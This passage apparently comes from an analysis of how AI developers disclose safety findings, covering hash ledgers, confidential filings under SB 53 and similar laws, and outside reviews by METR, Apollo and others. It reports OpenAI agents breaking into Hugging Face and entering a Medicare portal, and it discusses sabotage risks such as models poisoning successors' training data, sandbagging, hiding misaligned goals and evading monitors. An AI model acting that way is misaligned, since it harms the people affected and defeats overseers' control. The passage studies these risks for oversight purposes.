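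The organisations using the model might have helped to settle it, but Anthropic's terms at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had loosened the terms to let the organisations share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### A public ledger of hashes

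Anthropic later set up a public ledger with a hash for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic listed 7,349 entries. It had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. The company reveals each entry in stages:

| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
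| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project and the type of flaw, usually with the document behind the hash |

In its trial, Project Zero names the product immediately without describing the flaw, while Anthropic discloses the severity first and the product's name last in its ledger. Anthropic's order gives attackers less help in choosing where to look, but the product's users don't learn that they should be careful.

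According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the file behind each hash contains a description of the flaw, technical details and steps for reproducing it. The listed fields do not include a random string. Omitting one is probably safe here, because even someone who had found the same flaw would be very unlikely to guess a technical report word for word. It would not be safe for a short form that gave only a model's name and score, whose contents could be guessed.

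The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says this date can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the date they first saw the hash. Anthropic publishes a checksum of the data with each dated version of the page, so anyone who saves the checksum can tell whether the company later altered that version.

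The ledger let outsiders check whether Anthropic was keeping to its timetable. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten undisclosed entries that had passed the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but readers could check his count against the ledger. He also found patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, so someone else may have found those flaws first.

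A missed deadline on a public list is harder to overlook than ordinary silence, but nothing forces the developer to open the commitment. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. Waiting is reasonable in that case because publishing an unpatched flaw can help attackers. A developer with an embarrassing test result could give a similar excuse, and only the developer could judge whether it was true. The developer could guard against this by giving the file to an independent body with instructions to publish it on the agreed date.

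### Opening only the flattering version

A developer can also mislead people by making several commitments and opening only one. Suppose Larkfield's model has a true ability of 58%, and the company runs its 200-question test ten times with fresh questions, sealing each result. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 53%. If Larkfield opens only that one, the 95% confidence interval ends just below the 60% threshold and the model looks safer than it is, even though the score is genuine and the hash matches. A less honest company could seal a false report for every possible score and choose later which one to open.

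Readers can catch this only if they know how many commitments there are. Before testing, Larkfield could announce that it will publish one hash for each model and test on a single numbered list, and that readers should ignore any document whose hash is not on it.

Anthropic keeps every hash in its ledger and marks the entries it withdraws. Some withdrawals are innocent, since editing a finding's details produces a new hash and a new entry. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the commitment date, and cannot tell whether the company corrected a typing error or dropped a finding it did not want to disclose. The number of hashes is also an unreliable measure of the number of flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

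### Decisions that cannot wait

Even if a developer opens every commitment on time, people may have to act before they see the evidence. Larkfield's score rose by 14 points in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, the company would have a model at about 65% by the end of a 90-day embargo. The public would then read that Larkfield's model was below the 60% threshold when its newest model was already above it. Anthropic has similarly called the vulnerabilities it publishes "a lagging indicator" of what models can do.

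Larkfield can reduce this drawback by publishing the verdict immediately and delaying only the score. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in the Transformer article that companies should disclose a capability soon after they notice it, so that the public has more time to prepare.

Incidents can also be evidence of danger, and developers have to decide how quickly to report them. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic to commit to a full report on three incidents, and asked "By what date?" If a developer promises to investigate and publish but sets no date, outsiders don't know when to start treating silence as a failure.

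On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Much of the delay was a failure of detection, since at least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew. The company then took between 10 and 40 days to report it.

OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. But Project Zero and Anthropic both aim to publish within seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because the people at risk need to act. Whatever legal deadline applied, the portal's operators also needed to act, and OpenAI could have told them privately without revealing anything to rivals or attackers.

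## Confidential filing with governments

A developer that delays publishing a finding, or never publishes it, can still give it to a government immediately. In most arrangements, a law requires the developer to file, or an agency invites it to. The agency provides a protected channel, such as a secure web portal, and limits which of its staff can read the filings. Lawmakers usually exempt the filings from public-records law, because otherwise anyone, including a rival, could request a copy. Some laws also require the developer or the agency to publish a summary.

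A confidential filing can include exact results. Larkfield could give officials its 58% score, the 44% score from six months earlier, its questions and its elicitation methods. Officials would see both the thin margin and the trend, and rivals would see nothing. But the public would have to rely on those officials to catch a false claim, judge the test and act in time. How well they can do this depends partly on what the law requires the developer to hand over, which can be much less than the full results.

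### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), it was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", the covered companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

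SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

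Only some of the documents that the law requires are public:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk, including thresholds | The public | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days |
| Report on a newly released model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
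| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Anonymised, combined information about incidents | Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2027 |

An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the switch to confidential filing among several changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

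There is a reasonable case for confidential filing when a company uses a model only internally. Outsiders know very little about such a model, so a published assessment would tell rivals a great deal and could lead them to speed up their own work. But confidential filing also keeps this information from the public. Under SB 53, the public therefore learns the least about internal models, which are also the hardest for it to examine.

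The Office of Emergency Services (OES) may not learn much more from a confidential filing than a reader would from a one-line public verdict. The developer files a summary of its assessment, but SB 53 does not list what the summary must contain. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Larkfield could probably comply by writing that its internal model remained below the bioweapons threshold, without mentioning the 58% figure.

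The developer's freedom to set its own filing schedule also matters, because scores rise quickly. If Larkfield kept gaining 14 points every six months and included its scores, quarterly filings would show 58%, 65% and then 72%. If it filed yearly, the next filing after 58% would show 86%. Larkfield would have to argue that a yearly schedule was "reasonable", but the law doesn't require OES to agree to it in advance.

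SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The report can be short, since OES asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use.

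Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that this narrow definition could make it harder for governments to address future harms. It might exclude incidents such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, both of which involved OpenAI's agents. Neither is known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

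The exemption from the California Public Records Act covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees. It applies to whole documents, so a journalist has no right under the Act to see even the harmless parts. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified. But they don't have to send OES the full version, so perhaps nobody outside the company has seen the missing passages.

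The annual reports that begin in 2027 will reveal little of the confidential information to the public. They must cover incidents that OES has reviewed, but not the internal-use assessments. Few incidents are likely to meet the definition. If one did, removing the company's name would do little to protect the company, because journalists would probably have covered the event.

### New York and the European Union

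New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and public reports. Large developers must also file summaries of their internal-use assessments with the state's Department of Financial Services every three months.

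But New York's regulator has more control over what it receives. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes several differences. A developer can depart from the quarterly schedule only if the department agrees. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The department can write rules to implement the law, and could presumably use them to specify what a summary must contain. Its annual reports, which begin in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could describe trends in the internal-use filings.

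The department will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. The list reveals nothing about any model, but it lets outsiders see which companies have not registered.

California and New York both allow for a possible federal reporting system. If California recognises a federal standard as at least equivalent to its own, developers can follow that standard for incidents instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. New York would still require copies of any reports that developers sent to federal authorities. If the federal agency kept those reports secret, California might not learn about incidents that New York knew of.

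The European Union asks for more detail than either state. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Most of the leading developers have signed a July 2025 Code of Practice that sets out a way to meet these duties. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report before they release a model. In it they must justify the release, explain their safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Larkfield would have to explain why a margin of two points was enough, which it could avoid doing in California.

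The Code asks signatories to publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. However, the EU's general law on access to documents allows an overriding public interest to outweigh a company's commercial interests. California's exemption does not allow that balancing.

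Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these companies' duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

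### The US testing framework

An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A voluntary federal arrangement replaced it. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

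The government receives the model itself, so officials can run their own tests and don't have to trust the developer's figures. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems. The NSA's director decides which models the arrangement covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

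Officials completed a framework for these reviews by the start of August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and would restrict and log employees' access to them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

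CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public could not tell what the government had tested, what standard it had applied or whether Astra had met it. Announcing only that a model was reviewed may reassure people more than the review justifies.

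Critics concentrate on the secrecy of the rules. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups (2026) argued that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, though it might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Their reason was that the review lets officials deny or restrict the public's access to an important technology. They added that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench their position, and that Congress needed to see the framework to legislate well. The signatories included both progressive and free-market groups.

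A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy. He thought the reviews were mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it attack and defend computer systems. It would want to keep that work private anyway. He also thought the framework probably concealed little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He compared AI today to aviation in the 1920s, when engineers and regulators still had decades of learning ahead. But he conceded that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

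His argument about cyber operations is a good reason to withhold test results and tasks, but a weaker one to withhold the rules on who decides, by when and with what consequences. Secrecy might also stop developers from exploiting the rules, for example by training a model to score just below a threshold. This could justify keeping the benchmarks classified, but the leading developers already know what is in the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the administration feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy therefore keeps the framework from the public and smaller companies, but not from the companies best placed to exploit it.

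The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process. The government released 132 pages in September, which Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly".

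On 30 October, twelve weeks after the original request, the government withheld everything in a further set of 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which total 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government discussions |
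| Draft executive order, cited as the record covering legal authority | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government withheld the messages on the grounds that the trusted partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. Commercial secrecy therefore helps keep the public from learning who has early access to the most powerful models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. A judge could read the pages in private and order some of them released, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

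The government has not claimed that every unpublished detail is classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended the government's approach by saying that unclassified information need not be broadcast to everyone. That is true of a company's test results, but it is not a strong argument for keeping rules secret from the companies and citizens they affect.

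### How a filing can leak

A confidential filing reveals nothing to rivals as long as the agency keeps it secret. But an agency that collects filings from several developers is a more attractive target for hackers than any single filing would be. In 2019, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged a group of people over a scheme in which hackers broke into its filing system in 2016 and traders profited from unpublished company results. A stolen filing about an AI model could help a rival choose its next research project, or show a hostile state which company's weights were worth stealing.

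SB 53 requires OES to protect the internal-use filings from unauthorised access and to limit them to staff with a "specific need to know". Those staff could still take what they remember to an AI company, since AI companies want to hire people who can interpret dangerous-capability evaluations. FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* describes an unproven allegation from another field, that a former government software engineer told colleagues he had copied social security data to a thumb drive and planned to share it with his new employer. Access logs can help to catch copying on that scale, but they cannot detect that a former official remembers a score such as "58%, up from 44%". Waiting periods before staff can join a developer would help more, since a score loses much of its value to rivals within months.

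Sharing reports between agencies creates more copies and more readers. In California, OES and the attorney general can pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so. New York's regulator can also share incident reports with other government bodies. Sharing is useful because a health department may need a warning about a biological risk more than an emergency office does. But once a federal agency has a copy, federal law, rather than California's exemption, determines who can see it.

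The government may also use a finding for its own purposes, even if nobody else sees it. Some of these uses protect people, such as the June order's provision for trusted partners to get early access to models to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. But a result showing that a model can break into hardened systems is just as useful to an agency that wants to break into them, and a foreign government would reasonably count the NSA among such agencies.

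Officials could also use what they learn to reward or punish companies. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy accused the administration of using regulatory power to pit companies against each other and of retaliating against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so this is one side's account. Even so, a developer that feared such treatment would have reason to file as little as the law allowed, or to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

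### Whether the agency can use what it learns

A filing protects the public only if someone in the agency can understand it. The US government's main centre for testing AI, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had lost staff, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In California, filings go to an emergency-management office, which runs the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office is a sensible place to send a warning about a cyberattack, but its staff may struggle to judge a virology test. New York's financial regulator has almost a decade of experience in cybersecurity and will charge large developers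 to cover the cost of its new AI office.

An agency that receives only a developer's conclusion can miss a serious mistake in the work behind it. Tests of AI agents can have a similar weakness. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that a test can miss a serious mistake if it checks only the agent's final answer and not the steps that led to it.

Even an agency that understands a filing may have no duty or power to act on it. SB 53 requires OES to review incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and it gives OES no power to stop a company from using or releasing a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework, for example if Larkfield promised extra safeguards at 60% and failed to add them when its model reached 65%. But OES would hold the evidence, and the provision that lets it pass on reports mentions incident reports and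 reports from employees, not the internal-use summaries.

Employees may be the best protection against a false or evasive filing in California. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting the company to the attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or has broken the law. An evaluator at Larkfield who knew that a summary was misleading could therefore report it. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that provision.

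The agency needs supervision too. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff at the federal testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, and outsiders cannot easily tell while the centre publishes nothing. Legislators can question officials, but they need some idea of what to ask. OES could help, without revealing any results, by publishing how many internal-use summaries it has received and which companies sent them.

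Another country's evaluators can also provide a check if they can test the same model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes the report, which neither company had confirmed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official told Politico that this was the office's policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic had already declined to give AISI advance access to Mythos 5.1.

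The US government understandably wants to see American models first, especially models that could help an attacker. But AISI publishes some of its results under the models' names, and the American centre has stopped publishing. If AISI has to wait until after a model's release, or never gets access, people in both countries lose what may be the only government test result they could have read.

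## Outside reviewers who see the evidence and publish a conclusion

An agency that receives a confidential filing may never tell the public its opinion of the filing. A developer can instead show its evidence to an outside reviewer, a person or organisation independent of the company. The reviewer reads the developer's full case, including passages that the developer will redact from the public version, questions staff, and asks for evidence that the case left out. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on whether the developer's conclusion holds and whether the redacted passages matter to it.

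Outside testers add evidence about a model, while outside reviewers judge whether all the evidence, including the company's own, supports the company's conclusion. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes it as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods.

Larkfield could show a reviewer the same scores, questions and methods that it could file with officials. The reviewer might then publish that the model was below the threshold, that the margin was small, and that the next model would probably cross it. Rivals would not see either score, but the public would have to trust the reviewer. How much trust is justified depends on what the reviewer saw, who chose the reviewer, and what the contract allowed the reviewer to say.

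### Five redactions in one report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example of such a review. Anthropic's report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data. METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

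METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

| Criterion | What METR asks | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Mostly. One passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label "public safety" |
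| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Publishing any of the five would have cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage cheaply |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

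Materiality is the criterion readers are least able to judge, because a blacked-out passage looks the same whether it hides a minor detail or the weakest step in the argument. A redaction can be both justified and material, as METR found in its earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had redacted an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute measures how much computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. The estimate was commercially sensitive, but it helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability.

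In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic should keep the estimate private but asked it to describe what it had removed. The final report therefore stated that METR had seen such an estimate, which let readers know what kind of evidence was missing and who had examined it. However, METR could not directly verify the estimate, so it too had to rely on the company's word.

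METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but that conclusion alone would have made the review sound more favourable than it was. METR also rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately, and found significant problems in the reasoning behind both of the report's overall conclusions and three of its four general claims. It was uncertain whether to accept one of those claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch new and concerning skills.

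METR rated the information in the report as sufficient for every claim where it gave a rating, so the main weakness was the reasoning rather than withheld information. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer that publishes only a one-line endorsement can therefore leave out as much as a developer does.

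The four criteria cover passages that a developer wrote and then removed, but not facts that it never put in the report. METR said it had not assessed whether Anthropic should have published what it revealed only in private correspondence. In that correspondence, Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check by hand to see that these tasks did not look more worrying than the others. METR published the figure and downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

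Anthropic also told METR about faults in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model's real performance was probably lower than Anthropic had reported. That made the model slightly less worrying, but the faults led METR to expect more undetected errors in the report's other experiments. Anthropic's report had no redactions at those points, yet its readers could not have known about either problem.

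Anthropic has also used Claude to check whether the company was redacting too much. An AI model can examine every passage cheaply, and may find places where staff have removed more than their stated reason justifies. But the check is internal, since Anthropic makes the model and writes its instructions.

### The assurance checklist

A reviewer cannot inspect everything a developer does, so its opinion rests on assumptions. In the 2025 pilot, METR listed ten of these in an "assurance checklist". It asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. They included the following:

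- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to its thresholds.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
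- Anthropic had held back nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

The last item does the most to prevent selective disclosure. A company could otherwise mislead a reviewer by leaving out an inconvenient test, as Milgrom's salesman leaves out his worst data. To hide a test, the company now has to make a false statement or decline to confirm the item, and the reviewer will notice if it declines. METR had used a similar list in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.

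Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. The public therefore knows the questions but not whether Anthropic confirmed every assumption.

Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because that reasoning is useful for spotting bad intentions only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that its answer might be wrong. It revised parts of its report and later described the issue publicly. There is no sign that Anthropic had tried to deceive METR, but a company filling in a checklist can confirm only what it knows, and it may not look further until a reviewer asks a follow-up question.

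METR also wanted to check the answers against what staff believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is weak evidence. Suppose Larkfield gave a false answer, and one in five of the relevant employees knew it was false and would say so. A reviewer who interviewed one employee at random would have a 20% chance of finding out. With five interviews the chance would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it would be 89%. If Larkfield chose the employees itself, the chance might be close to zero however many the reviewer interviewed.

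The review also led Anthropic to change its report. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, though METR had also found some new ones. The fixes improved the report, but readers of the final version saw less disagreement than the reviewers had started with, so METR published both sets of numbers. For Opus 4.6, it went further and reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the first version because that was the one Anthropic had originally submitted.

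### The right to publish

Under its non-disclosure agreement for the 2025 pilot, METR had to let Anthropic check the review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood the check was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve conclusions. But that understanding was informal, so METR's freedom to criticise depended partly on Anthropic's restraint.

OpenAI set stricter terms for a pilot in summer 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they had no right to reveal independently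 what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

There were good reasons to keep most of the 61 pages private, since a detailed account of a monitoring system could help people or AI agents get around it. Those reasons do not justify hiding that OpenAI removed something, because readers cannot tell a summary with unmarked cuts from a complete one.

The two groups also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and Reuters described how the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions, the report lost nothing that mattered to its conclusions, which they still endorsed. They also praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But OpenAI could influence the report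 without a veto, because the investigators said that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it were influenced by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

Companies and evaluators then began to negotiate over "embedded" evaluation, in which reviewers work inside a company for weeks or months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

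Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Those terms are more generous than the ones in its summer pilot. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on how "confidential" is defined.

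### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its new terms two days after Reuters published its account. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Staff can otherwise share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

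Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal their contents. METR has promised to describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

These terms strengthen METR's four criteria by giving it the right to comment on redactions, which it did in 2025 because Anthropic had asked it to. Fixing the categories in advance matters for the same reason as fixing a threshold. If Anthropic could decide what counted as sensitive after reading a draft, it could choose a definition that included an embarrassing passage.

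Other reviewers have fewer rights. Those who carry out narrow reviews need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Reviewers at the next level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. So far only METR has employee-level access as well.

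Anthropic presents the lower levels as a trial period and says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review. Being careful with a new partner's access is reasonable, but requiring approval for its conclusions is harder to justify, since redactions in narrow categories would protect the same secrets. Outsiders have the most reason to accept redactions when the subject is biological risk, so they especially need a reviewer there who can say whether the redactions went too far.

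### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will examine gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help analyse and debug training runs.

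Apollo has published the most detailed terms, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

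The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo calls this confirmation an "attestation". If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can supply. Apollo's right to report a refusal discourages OpenAI from using that control. If an engineer tells Apollo that a warning sign appeared late in a training run and OpenAI will not confirm it, readers who learn of the refusal will suspect that the answer was unwelcome. OpenAI therefore has a reason to confirm anything harmless. Readers may still be wrong about a refusal, because OpenAI might be protecting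 a training method.

The arrangements differ most in what the public is entitled to know about the gaps:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can publish | What it can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Its full review, after Anthropic checked it | Whether they were justified and material |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | A broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI | Nothing independently |
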